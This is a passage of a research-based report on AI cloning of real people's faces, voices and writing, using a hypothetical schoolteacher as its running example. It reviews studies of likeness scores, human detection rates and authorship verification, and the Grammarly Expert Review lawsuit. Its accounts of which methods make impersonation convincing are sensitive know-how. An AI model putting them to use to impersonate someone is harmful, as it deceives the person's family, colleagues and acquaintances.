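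Human judges are limited too, because most of them have never met the person. Ren and colleagues point out that a stranger can compare a clone with a photo but may miss the small things that make someone look like herself. The teacher's sister might notice that a clone looks slightly off even if a stranger finds it convincing.

### What current systems do with one photo

Commercial image models have quickly become better at reproducing a person's face from a photo. Xiao and colleagues collected full-body pictures from a stock-photo site and paired them with 100 invented scenes, such as someone shooting a basketball. The prompts didn't describe the person's appearance, so the models had to take it from the photo. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored 0.85 for facial similarity, up from 0.33 for the older GPT-Image-1.5. Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 0.59.

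Ren and colleagues tested models on photos of about 300 people and found lower scores for new scenes, 0.64 for GPT-Image-2 and 0.50 for Nano Banana 2. They compared each output with an average of several photos of the person, which gives less credit for copying the one photo supplied. That probably explains part of the gap, though the scenes and the people also differed. The scores fell to 0.56 and 0.49 when the face was small in the picture. They also fell when the same picture was edited repeatedly. GPT-Image-2 started at about 0.71 and fell to 0.53 after four edits, because each edit began with the small errors of the last.

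More photos still help. When Ren and colleagues built a reusable profile of each person from a set of photos and combined it with the same two models, the scores rose to 0.78 and 0.75. They work for Phota Labs, which sells this profile system, so the result is unsurprising. But they also ran about 1,000 blind comparisons, judged only by the people in the pictures and others who knew them, and these judges preferred the profile versions too. The teacher's 200 public photos therefore make her easier to clone well than someone with a single profile picture.

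Some image models can now also keep a person's appearance consistent across pictures. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes that Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to 14 reference images and can keep five characters consistent. Someone could use such a system to place the same real person in a series of invented scenes. People tend to be more willing to believe an event happened when several photos of it agree, but that agreement is little evidence if all the photos were generated from the same references.

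Video is harder because the face must stay recognisable as the person moves. In *FaithfulFaces*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave each system one photo of a person and requested scenes with large head movements or partly hidden faces, such as a boxing routine. They made 600 videos of 30 people with each system. The commercial systems Kling and Vidu scored 0.42 and 0.28. The researchers' own method scored 0.54, but the person still looked like someone else in many frames.

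Video of a person talking to a camera is much easier to generate. In HeyGen's tests, the systems started from a real frame of the person and animated it to match a recording of their speech. Kling O3 Pro scored 0.838 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 scored 0.823, close to the 0.861 for genuine footage. Google's Veo 3.1 was further behind at 0.714. HeyGen's own Avatar V came first at 0.840, but it also had a reference video from which it could learn how the person moves and smiles. Someone who wanted to fake a statement by the teacher would need this kind of head-and-shoulders shot, which would be more convincing than a fake of her in a boxing match.

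### Can people tell the difference?

Most experiments on generated faces test whether they pass as real photos, without requiring them to resemble a particular person. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, tested clones of real people. They gave ChatGPT a photo of each of 100 celebrities and asked for a new picture of the same person in a different pose. They then showed 115 people a mix of real and generated pictures, each labelled with the celebrity's name. The participants were right 52% of the time, no better than guessing. They tended to answer "real", and the researchers estimate that they recognised only 32% of the fakes.

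Knowing the celebrity's face well made people better at accepting real photos but, if anything, slightly worse at rejecting generated ones. A familiar face that looks right probably reassures people. In another experiment, two real photos, labelled as real, appeared on either side of the picture being judged, and accuracy rose to 58%, which is better than chance but too low to rely on.

Other studies disagree about how well people can tell AI-generated portraits from real ones. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), participants were right about portraits 54% of the time. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), Kim and Kim found an average of 85% among 1,664 people. They made their portraits with ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3 from written descriptions of real photos, so the faces only roughly matched the originals. ChatGPT's portraits were harder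 to detect than Imagen's.

One likely reason for the gap is that Kramer and colleagues adjusted the colour, contrast and blur of the generated pictures to match the real ones. This could hide some of the odd textures or painted look that many of Kim and Kim's participants said they had looked for, though someone trying to deceive others would also have good reason to touch up a picture first. Another possible reason is that Kim and Kim recruited people online with a game-like test that gave them a shareable score, which may have attracted people who were good at it.

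Accuracy also varied widely between people around the 85% average. Among those using phones, it fell by about 0.6 percentage points for each year of age, which implies a gap of about 24 points between a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old. The decline was less than half as steep on computers. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that leading AI models beat young adults at the task, though people's confidence was still a better guide than the models' to whether their answers were right.

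For video, HeyGen showed three trained raters 18 pairs of clips, each with one real clip and one made by Avatar V, and asked them to pick the real one. They were right 77.8% of the time, though that figure is rough because it comes from only 54 judgments. Having the real clip alongside also made the task easier than it would be online. Even so, at least one rater chose the fake in 11 of the 18 pairs.

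None of these experiments tested whether people can spot a fake of someone they know personally. The teacher's colleagues have seen her face from many angles and in many moods, so they might be harder to fool than an actor's fans. But participants in the experiments knew that some of the pictures were fake. A parent who comes across a picture of the teacher in a group chat has had no such warning and is probably looking at it on a phone.

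## How does a model copy a voice from a short recording?

People recognise a voice by several features at once. Pitch depends on how fast the speaker's vocal folds vibrate. Timbre makes two people sound different when they sing the same note. It comes largely from the size and shape of the throat, mouth and nose, which strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. Timing covers pace, rhythm and pauses. Accent covers how someone pronounces vowels and consonants, and how their pitch rises and falls over a sentence.

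All of these vary within one person. The schoolteacher sounds different when she shouts across a playground, has a cold or chats to a podcast host. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) argues that voices aren't unique imprints. A short clip of the teacher catches only part of her range, so a model copying her voice has to fill in the rest from what it has learned about other people's voices.

### How software compares voices

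Software compares voices using speaker embeddings, which are lists of a few hundred numbers computed from recordings. They work much like the embeddings in face recognition. A developer trains a model on recordings of thousands of people, each labelled with the speaker's identity, until recordings of the same person produce similar lists and recordings of different people don't. Nobody decides what each number means, but because each person says many different things, the words don't help identify the speaker, and the numbers come to reflect mainly pitch, timbre and lasting habits of speech.

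*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested eleven speech models on recordings of 100 American public figures. With real recordings, the four most accurate models had error rates below 2% at the cut-off where false matches and missed matches were equally common. Human listeners did far worse, judging two real recordings of the same person to be from different people 31% of the time.

But the models' scores were a poorer guide to what people hear. Tang and Groh collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on real voices, clones and blends of two voices. Even the model that best predicted these judgments, which had a 12% error rate at identifying speakers, explained only 61% of the variation not due to chance. Listeners also accepted high-scoring synthetic voices less often than the results for real recordings would predict. A high similarity score can therefore overstate how much a clone sounds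 like the teacher.

### Typing the words or acting them

Someone who wants to fake a recording of the teacher saying something new can type the words or speak them. Text-to-speech turns typed words into speech in her voice. The model has to generate the timing, stress and intonation, with only the reference clip as a guide to how she talks.

Voice conversion changes the voice in a recording of another person while keeping the words. Typically, the software first converts the speech into a form that keeps the words but loses most of what identifies the speaker, then rebuilds the sound with the target's voice. The result keeps much of the original timing and intonation. A former pupil who does a good impression of the teacher could act out the lines and let the software supply her timbre, though some of the pupil's own accent might remain too.

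### How VALL-E continues a recording

VALL-E, which Microsoft researchers introduced in January 2023, can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio. Earlier text-to-speech systems often needed fine-tuning or a separate speaker-embedding model, and did noticeably worse on people missing from their training data. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how VALL-E treats speech as a sequence of tokens to continue, the way a language model treats text.

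Sound doesn't come in tokens. A recording of the kind used for VALL-E has 24,000 measurements a second, each with 65,536 possible values, which is far too much to predict one value at a time. VALL-E therefore uses a neural codec, a model trained to compress audio and restore it. The codec divides each second into 75 frames and computes an embedding for each one. It then replaces each embedding with eight tokens, each pointing to an entry in a different codebook, which is a fixed list of 1,024 entries. The entry from the first codebook roughly matches the frame, the entry from the second approximates the remaining error, and so on through all eight. The early codebooks capture broad properties such as who is speaking, and the later ones add fine detail.

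Three seconds of the teacher's podcast would become

$$3 \times 75 \times 8 = 1{,}800 \text{ tokens}.$$

Because $1{,}024 = 2^{10}$, each token takes 10 bits, and the whole clip takes 18,000 bits. The uncompressed recording would take 1,152,000 bits, which is 64 times as many. The codec can still turn the tokens into her recognisable voice, even though its training data included no recordings of her.

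To make her say a new sentence, the software converts the text into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. It gives the language model the phonemes of the clip, the phonemes of the new sentence and the clip's 225 tokens from codebook one. The model then predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats:

$$p(c_1,\dots,c_T \mid x,\tilde c)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(c_t \mid c_{<t},\,\tilde c,\,x)$$

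Here $x$ is the phonemes, $\tilde c$ is the clip's tokens, $c_t$ is the new token for frame $t$, and $c_{<t}$ is all the new tokens before it. The product sign multiplies the probabilities of each token, given what came before, to give the probability of the whole sequence.

The model continues the clip in her voice because, in its training recordings, the person speaking at the start was nearly always still speaking a few seconds later, in the same room and the same mood. The most likely continuation of her clip is therefore more speech in her voice. This also explains why VALL-E copied emotion and echo from the clips it was given, as Wang and colleagues found. If the podcast host recorded her in a bare kitchen, the clone may sound as if it is in one too.

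A second model fills in the other seven codebooks one at a time, predicting all the frames in each codebook at once. For a ten-second sentence, the language model predicts 750 tokens one by one, and the second model adds 5,250 in seven passes. The codec then turns the 6,000 tokens into sound. This is reference conditioning, so nobody has to train a model on the teacher's voice.

VALL-E learned from 60,000 hours of English speech by more than 7,000 people, hundreds of times as much speech as earlier systems used. The recordings came from the LibriVox audiobook project, whose volunteers had agreed to very broad reuse but made the recordings before a system like VALL-E existed.

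### What has changed since 2023

The first codec language models sometimes skipped or repeated words. *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes successors that also predict which part of the text each stretch of sound belongs to, which makes the output more reliable. Other successors need less training data because they add an intermediate step between the text and the codec tokens. The VALL-E 2 model reached what its developers call human parity on two standard collections of English speech. Those collections are mostly recordings of people reading aloud, which is easier to imitate than the teacher chatting and interrupting herself.

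Codec language models now dominate among systems with openly available weights, according to *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026). Other systems use diffusion or flow matching, as image generators do. Commercial services keep their designs secret. Training data has grown and become more like ordinary conversation. Emilia2, which includes podcasts and interviews, is nearly four times the size of VALL-E's training set.

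### Scores for likeness and clarity

Developers usually report a speaker-similarity score, which is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the clone and a real recording. They also check whether the clone said the right words. Speech-recognition software transcribes it, and the word error rate compares the transcript with the script:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

$S$ is the number of wrong words, $D$ the number of missing words, $I$ the number of extra words, and $N$ the number of words in the script. If a 40-word message has one wrong word and one missing word, the rate is 5%. Some errors may come from the transcription software.

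A clone can score perfectly on this measure and sound nothing like the person. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI voices are easier to understand than human voices* (2026) describes experiments in which people even understood clones better than the original speakers against background noise. PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* reports that listeners in the same research also rated the clones as more distinct and slightly stronger in regional accent.

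Listeners' ratings come closest to measuring whether a clone would fool someone. In the VALL-E tests, people rated how much each clone resembled its speaker, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. VALL-E scored 0.93 points higher than the best earlier system. When raters compared the naturalness of clones and real recordings in another collection, the clones scored 0.04 points higher, effectively a tie. But these raters knew they were assessing speech quality, unlike someone answering a phone call.

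### Do listeners accept the clone as the same person?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 Americans who were not famous. They used two short recordings of each person and ElevenLabs, a commercial service that cost as little as $5 a month. They then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked, without mentioning AI, whether both came from the same person.

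The median listener answered "same" for every pair of real clips from one speaker and for 83% of pairs that combined a real clip with its clone. The figure was 11% for pairs of real clips from different people with similar voices, so listeners weren't answering "same" to everything.

The clones in Tang and Groh's experiment did worse, although they came from a newer commercial system. Listeners accepted them as the same person 59% of the time, but they accepted two different real recordings of one person only 69% of the time. Barrington and colleagues' speakers had all recorded themselves through the same web application, while Tang and Groh took clips from separate interviews and podcasts, where microphones and moods differ. That probably explains much of the gap between the experiments. Tang and Groh's results also call for caution because their ten most active listeners provided 30% of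 the judgments.

Someone who has heard the teacher once or twice is in a similar position to these listeners. If a voice message in her name sounds slightly unfamiliar, that is weak evidence of a clone, because her real messages may sound unfamiliar too.

### Do listeners notice that it is artificial?

Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people to judge single clips as real or AI-generated. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, ran three experiments with 50 British listeners each, using 40 real voices. One experiment compared the real voices with clones, another compared them with AI voices that imitated nobody in particular, and the third included all three types of voice. Müller and Choong used an online listening game to gather 35,532 judgments on real clips and the output of 138 old and new speech systems.

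| Experiment | Listeners | How often they took real voices for human | How often they took synthetic voices for human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 67% | 39% |
| Lavan and colleagues, real voices and clones | 50 | 62% | 58% |
| Lavan and colleagues, all three kinds of voice | 50 | 72% | 70% (clones only) |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 64% | 29% |

In Lavan and colleagues' experiments, people could barely distinguish the clones from real voices, if at all. The way the researchers prepared the clips helps to explain this. They cloned each voice from about four minutes of speech, regenerated clips that had obvious flaws, and removed breaths and background noise from both the real and cloned recordings. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) lists audible breaths among the features that help people spot synthetic speech. An impostor would also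 discard bad takes, but could not clean up the real voices that listeners compare the clones with.

People mistook the generic AI voices for human less often, about 40% of the time. Good clones also apparently made people doubt real voices. Listeners judged the same 40 real recordings to be human 81% of the time when the alternatives were generic AI voices, but only 62% when they were clones.

Müller and Choong found the same thing over a longer period. Between the 2021 and 2026 versions of their game, players' accuracy fell only slightly on synthetic clips, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but fell from 72.7% to 64.1% on real ones. Accuracy on synthetic clips also varied between systems. Players mistook clips from commercial services for human speech 39% of the time, the same rate as in Barrington and colleagues' study, but were better at spotting many of the older designs. People who choose to play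 a game about fakes may also be more suspicious than someone who answers a call from the school.

Practice doesn't seem to help people detect synthetic voices much. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic voices but didn't make their answers more accurate. Players of Müller and Choong's game were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds, and those who continued past fifteen rounds were right 71% of the time. Some of that improvement may reflect weaker players giving up. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found that people detected both fake faces and fake voices better than chance, but that skill at one didn't carry over to the other.

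### Voices that listeners know

Most of these results come from people listening to strangers' voices. Tang and Groh used the voices of public figures, but listeners failed to name the speaker in 78% of trials. The evidence on whether a parent or close friend would do better is thin and contradictory, though it seems natural that they would.

*Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 28 Spanish listeners could tell real interview clips of Spanish celebrities from cloned ones. They were right 76.7% of the time when they knew the voice and 73.9% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance in so small a group. The researchers cite an earlier survey in which accuracy was about 50% for unfamiliar voices and 80% for familiar ones.

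Familiarity with a speaker may even make a cloned voice harder to detect. CREST's *Synthetic celebs fabricated family protecting against a new breed of cybercrime* describes a preliminary study of 120 people, who identified 63% of synthetic clips of Donald Trump as fake, but about 73% of those of Linus Sebastian, who has a smaller following. One listener decided a clip must be genuine because the speaker was an "idiot". The study used only two speakers, though, so the difference could be due to the quality of each clone.

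The case closest to the teacher's involves a university professor whose voice the participants knew. They recognised the professor's clone as fake only 37% of the time, according to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026). If the choice was between real and fake, random guessing would have been more accurate. Perhaps people who hear a familiar voice focus on whose it is and stop asking whether it is real, as seems to happen with familiar faces. But this result comes from one professor's voice, and students don't know a professor's voice as well as their mother's.

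In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and a friend's. They tended to find the clones less trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings, or at best about equal, while strangers tended to prefer the clones. The researchers suggest that cloning models may smooth accents and speaking styles towards a common norm that strangers like. This seems to conflict with the background-noise research, in which listeners heard stronger accents, though the two studies used different speakers and may have used different models. Preferring a friend's real voice in a calm comparison is also easier than recognising a clone on a bad line during an urgent call, as the target of a telephone fraud would have to do.

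### Singing, and the difference between a voice and a genre

Voice conversion suits singing well because someone else can perform the song. The software replaces the performer's timbre with the target's and keeps the melody and timing. But fans also recognise a singer by how she bends a note or delays a phrase, and a converter will mostly keep the performer's habits instead. Singing converters also work on speech. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one to make the spoken clips for their pilot experiment in *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels*.

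Copying a genre is different from copying a person's voice. Thousands of performers share the instruments, chords, subjects and ways of singing typical of a country ballad. A model can produce one in a voice that belongs to nobody, and it then hasn't cloned any singer, even if it learned from many singers' recordings without permission. This distinction is relevant to lawsuits over the music generator Suno and over the synthetic hosts in Google's NotebookLM. It is less clear in a small genre with one dominant singer. If most of a model's examples come from her, a request that names only the genre may produce a voice very close to hers.

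## How well can a model imitate someone's writing and opinions?

A parent who gets an email from the schoolteacher can't see her face or hear her voice. The parent can only judge whether the message sounds like her, shows knowledge she would have, and says something she would say. A model could copy her chatty style but get the date of the school trip wrong, or get the date right but sound as formal as a press release. It could also correctly predict that she opposes a ban on phones in school, but argue against the ban in words she would never use.

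Researchers mostly use separate experiments to test how well a model imitates someone's style, knows about their life and predicts their opinions. A model that does well at one of these may do badly at another, though people often treat them as one skill.

### Prompts, retrieval and fine-tuning

The simplest way to imitate the teacher's writing is to put a few of her blog posts into a prompt and ask for something new in the same style. This is reference conditioning, and it works much as it does for a voice, because the samples make some continuations more likely than others.

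Retrieval mainly supplies the model with knowledge. It helps when the person being imitated has written more than fits in a prompt, or when the facts matter. Software splits the person's texts into passages and computes an embedding for each one. When a message comes in, the software computes an embedding for it too and adds the passages with the closest embeddings to the prompt. If someone mentions last year's trip to York, the model receives the person's old post about York.

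Fine-tuning changes the weights. For a model that imitates her in conversation, each training example pairs the messages leading up to a reply, $x$, with the tokens of the reply she actually sent, $y_1$ to $y_T$. Training makes this loss smaller:

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to her next token, given the conversation and her reply so far. The loss is near zero when the model assigns her real words a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Training on thousands of her replies makes the model likely to reproduce habits such as skipping capital letters, without anyone describing them.

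### Five samples from an ordinary writer

Most impostors would probably start by prompting a model, since this takes no technical skill. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested this approach with writing by 400 people: 150 employees of Enron, whose emails became public during the investigation into the company's collapse, 100 bloggers, 100 Reddit users and 50 journalists. They gave each of six models five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another piece by that person, and had the model write that piece. They then used authorship verification software, which judges whether two texts have the same author. On real texts by these people, the software was right about 90% of the time.

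The software accepted 95% to 97% of the imitation news articles and about 96% of the emails as the target's own work. It accepted 50% to 66% of the Reddit posts, depending on the model, and only 17% to 21% of the blog posts.

Subject matter largely explains the high results for news and email. An article about oil prices resembles the work of a journalist who covers oil, whoever writes it. When four of the models wrote the same pieces from the summaries alone, without samples of the person's writing, the software still accepted 93% to 94% of the articles and about 85% of the emails. Samples did make some difference in a second test, in which other software tried to identify the author of each email from the 150 employees. The right person was among its top five choices about 60% of the time with samples and 28% without.

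Giving the models ten samples instead of two hardly changed the results. GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, also flagged most of the imitations. The teacher's blog is the kind of writing the models imitated worst.

### Can an imitation fool a forensic linguist?

Courts sometimes need to know who wrote a message. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife, Debbie, and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons and copied the habit, but forensic linguists found that he used them for a different grammatical purpose than she did.

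Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, describe that case and test whether a language model would do better than Starbuck. They gave GPT-4o samples of a person's emails, text messages or tweets, along with a text by somebody else, and had it rewrite the text in the person's style. Six verification methods then compared the result with the person's real writing. Each produced a score, $s$, which the researchers converted into a log-likelihood ratio:

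$$\text{LLR}=\log\frac{p(s\mid\text{same author})}{p(s\mid\text{different authors})}$$

A positive number means the score is more likely if one person wrote both texts than if two people did, and a negative number means the reverse. Nearly all the imitations got negative numbers. The evidence against them was weakest for emails and strongest for tweets. One method, AdHominem, often gave numbers too close to zero to be conclusive. Elaborate prompts did no better overall than a one-sentence request.

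Both research teams used Enron emails but got almost opposite results, probably mainly because of topic. Wang and colleagues' models wrote about the same subjects as the target, while Zeng and Nini's imitations used the content of a stranger's text. For three of their methods, Zeng and Nini also replaced most content words with grammatical labels, leaving the software to rely on grammar, function words and punctuation. Without topic as a clue, there was little sign that the model had captured the person's writing style.

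Two of the methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected real texts by other people. Zeng and Nini found that a likely cause was GPT-4o's vocabulary, which was consistently more varied than the targets' own. The teacher may open half her emails with "Just a quick one", so a model that keeps varying its openings will sound less like her. The researchers suspect that some of the methods were partly detecting machine-written text, as well as the absence of the target's habits. If so, those methods may fail once models write more like people.

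More determined attackers may already do better. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) cites work by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic attacks with open models fooled verification software up to 78% of the time.

### Borrowed sentences

In their own experiment, Gupta and Ishihara compared six models available in January 2026. They used public Amazon product reviews and chose the 100 reviewers with the most consistent style out of 2,144. For each reviewer, they gave every model three of that person's reviews, about 2,100 words in total, and asked it to write a new one about a different kind of product.

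The researchers measured success by the cosine distance between embeddings of writing style, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity used for faces and voices. Two real reviews by one person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. An imitation counted as a success if it came within 0.265 of the person's real reviews.

| Model | Successful imitations |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
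| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

On average, the imitations by every model except Gemini were further from the target's reviews than one random person's reviews are from another's.

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With the simpler of two prompts, its reviews contained 743 sentences identical to ones in the samples it had received. With the longer prompt, which forbade copying, they still contained 690. When the researchers compared each reviewer's own reviews with one another in the same way, they found 58 identical sentences. One of the sentences Gemini copied was the distinctive "And THAT is all that matters to me".

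Gupta and Ishihara treat copying the teacher's phrases as a failure of imitation, which is correct when measuring style. But a parent reading an email in her name would not care whether the model had learned her phrasing or copied it. Copying is still of limited use to an impostor, because the teacher won't have written the sentences that matter most in a fake, such as a request for money.

Every model except DeepSeek was better at imitating people with a consistent style. An unusual style made no reliable difference. Because the researchers picked the most consistent reviewers they could find, these models would probably do even worse with a typical person. Newer models may do better, though, and Gupta and Ishihara recommend repeating such tests regularly.

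### When acquaintances are the judges

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) tested imitations on people who knew the person being imitated. Twelve volunteers supplied their private message histories, some covering up to 11 years, with the agreement of the people they had messaged. The researchers then had 114 friends, relatives and other acquaintances chat by text for three minutes with either the real person or a model, and say which it was. The software delayed the models' replies to match each person's typing speed.

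Some of the models were leading commercial ones, which received a sample of the person's chats in the prompt. Others were versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, that the researchers fine-tuned on the person's messages. Nearly all the models could also retrieve memories from summaries of the old messages.

| Who was chatting | How often acquaintances took it for the real person |
|---|---|
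| GPT-4o, prompted | 5% |
| o1, prompted | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 500 examples | 25% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples | 35% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on all available messages | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

The prompted models were too polished and far too enthusiastic. Fine-tuning largely fixed the tone, although the fine-tuned models sometimes changed the subject for no reason. Fine-tuning a small model to match the best prompted one took only 500 examples and less than $5 of computing.

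Shi and colleagues also tried to separate style from knowledge. Some chats began with a general topic, such as pineapple on pizza, and others with a personal one, such as a favourite holiday. Adding memory to the best fine-tuned model raised its human-likeness rating on personal topics from 3.50 to 4.17 out of 7, but lowered it on general topics from 3.48 to 3.19, perhaps because the model inserted remembered details where they didn't belong. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Without memory, the model still passed as the real person 42% of the time, so style mattered more than facts in a three-minute chat.

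Close friends and siblings also did badly if they rarely texted the person. Those who texted the person often, or had more experience with AI, did better. Asking a model directly whether it was an AI didn't work, but questions about current events or the other person's surroundings usually revealed it. A model with web search could now answer a question about last night's football, but probably not one about what is on the table in front of the person it is imitating.

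These figures could be too high or too low for real life. The participants knew that they might be talking to a machine, and were suspicious enough to reject the real person 29% of the time. Most were computer science students in their early twenties, who may be harder to fool than the average parent. On the other hand, an impostor rarely has years of someone's private messages. A former partner or close friend of the teacher might, and would be much better placed to clone her writing than a stranger with her blog.

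### Fine-tuning on an author's complete works

Novelists publish far more text than the teacher does, and models can imitate them better. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers compared pairs of passages, one by an expert human writer and one by a model, without knowing which was which. The 28 expert readers, who had postgraduate training in creative writing, preferred the human passages when the model had only a prompt to work from.

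After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the experts switched to preferring the AI text. The odds ratio in favour of the AI text was 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style and 1.87 for quality of writing, where 1 would mean no preference. Among college-educated general readers, the ratios were 16.65 and 5.42. Fine-tuning apparently worked by removing signs of machine writing, such as frequent clichés. Zeng and Nini's results are consistent with this, since the model's default style stood out in their study too.

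These results show that the failure of prompted imitations isn't a general limit on what language models can do. But a reader can like a pastiche of a novelist without being deceived about who wrote it, so the results don't establish that anyone would mistake the text for the novelist's own work.

### Predicting what someone would say

A model can predict a person's opinions without copying their writing. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), researchers interviewed about 1,000 people and built a simulation of each one from the interview. They then compared each simulation's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, with the person's own answers.

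People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers took that into account:

$$\text{normalised accuracy}=\frac{\text{share of answers the simulation gets right}}{\text{share of answers the person repeats when asked again}}$$

If the teacher repeats 80% of her answers and a simulation of her matches 68% of her answers, it scores 68 ÷ 80, or 85%. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that the interview-based simulations scored 85% overall, which does not mean that they got 85% of the answers right.

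The scores also varied a lot between questions. With GPT-4o, raw accuracy was 70% on whether the country spends enough on health, but only 33% on whether it spends enough on space exploration, about what random guessing among the three main answers would give. It reached 89% on a question about the person's family circumstances at sixteen, a fact that may well have come up in the interview. The overall score therefore reflects knowledge of such facts as well as the ability to predict opinions.

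Some of the accuracy may come from patterns shared by a group rather than anything specific to the person. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* describes a model that used no interviews or individual records but correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84% of the time. A simple statistical model based on demographics was correct 77% of the time. Someone who knew only the teacher's age, job and country could make decent guesses about her views, but those guesses would reflect a stereotype of a teacher more than her own opinions.

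Answering a questionnaire is much easier than holding a conversation. A simulation only has to choose among fixed options, while an impostor has to decide what the person being imitated would bring up or leave out, and how they would put it.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments used very different amounts of text, and only some of it was public.

| Experiment | Text about each person | Was it public? | Most successful method | Judge |
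|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Five samples | Yes, though the emails came from an investigation | Prompt (the only one tested) | Software |
| Zeng and Nini | Emails, text messages or tweets | Tweets, and emails from the same investigation | Prompt (the only one tested) | Software |
| Gupta and Ishihara | Three product reviews | Yes | Prompt (the only one tested) | Software |
| Shi and colleagues | Private message histories | No | Fine-tuning with retrieval | Acquaintances |
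| *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* | Complete works | Published, but under copyright | Fine-tuning | Expert and general readers |
| *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* | An interview | No | Simulation from the interview | The person's own survey answers |

The best imitations of style came from fine-tuning on a lot of text. Experiments that used only a prompt and a few public samples mostly found poor imitation once the researchers had ruled out similarities due to topic or copying. None of the experiments tested fine-tuning on an ordinary person's public writing, which is the method most relevant to the teacher's blog. If she posted weekly for several years, the blog may contain enough text for fine-tuning to work moderately well. Shi and colleagues needed only 500 examples for fine-tuning to match a good prompt,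 although these were private chat replies, which are much shorter than blog posts.

How successful an imitation appears depends as much on the judge as on the method. Software compares hundreds or thousands of words and counts habits that people don't notice, while a parent might read only a two-line email about a cancelled class trip. An email that all of these programs would reject could therefore still fool every parent in the class, but none of these experiments tested the same imitation on both verification software and people who knew the writer.

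### Grammarly's "Expert Review"

In August 2025 Grammarly, an app that corrects people's writing, introduced Expert Review, a feature that offered feedback under the names of real writers. It came with a $12-a-month subscription. The journalist Julia Angwin describes how it worked in her complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026). When a user uploaded a draft, the app displayed a message that it was finding experts to review it. It then showed "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a short biography, and placed comments such as "Sharpen the opening" and "Lead with personal stake" under her name beside particular passages. Clicking on a comment brought up a longer suggestion "inspired" by her, and another click inserted sample text into the draft.

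The other names included Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the technology journalist Kara Swisher. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reports that the list also included dead people and fairly obscure academics, and that none of those named appear to have given permission. Angwin learned she was on the list from an article by another journalist, Casey Newton, who had found his own name there too.

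Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, at first defended the feature. It said it referred to the experts "because their published works are publicly available" and only for educational purposes, according to thehuman2ai's *Grammarly faces class action over AI expert review feature* (2026). The argument that publishing amounts to consent is weaker here than for training data, because Grammarly was selling advice under the writers' names.

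Angwin sued on 11 March 2026, and Grammarly disabled the feature the same day, according to the lawyer Schneider's *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* (2026). The A.V. Club's *Grammarly ditches "Expert Review" after expert rebellion and class action suit* reports that the company admitted it "fell short".

Angwin alleges that Superhuman used people's names and identities for profit without their consent, violating their right of publicity under California and New York law, and that it unjustly enriched itself. She also objects that Grammarly analysed her published work to work out what she would tell users, who might then blame her for a bad grade after following advice she never gave. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name the feature used without consent, which she estimates is at least hundreds of people. The complaint puts the amount in dispute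 at more than $5 million, the threshold for bringing this kind of class action in federal court.

The case went to Judge John G. Koeltl in the Southern District of New York, according to Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026). There were no public reports of a ruling by early December 2026, so Angwin's claims remain allegations. Withdrawing the feature doesn't end the case, because she is also suing over the months when it was on sale.

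### Is advice under a real name a clone?

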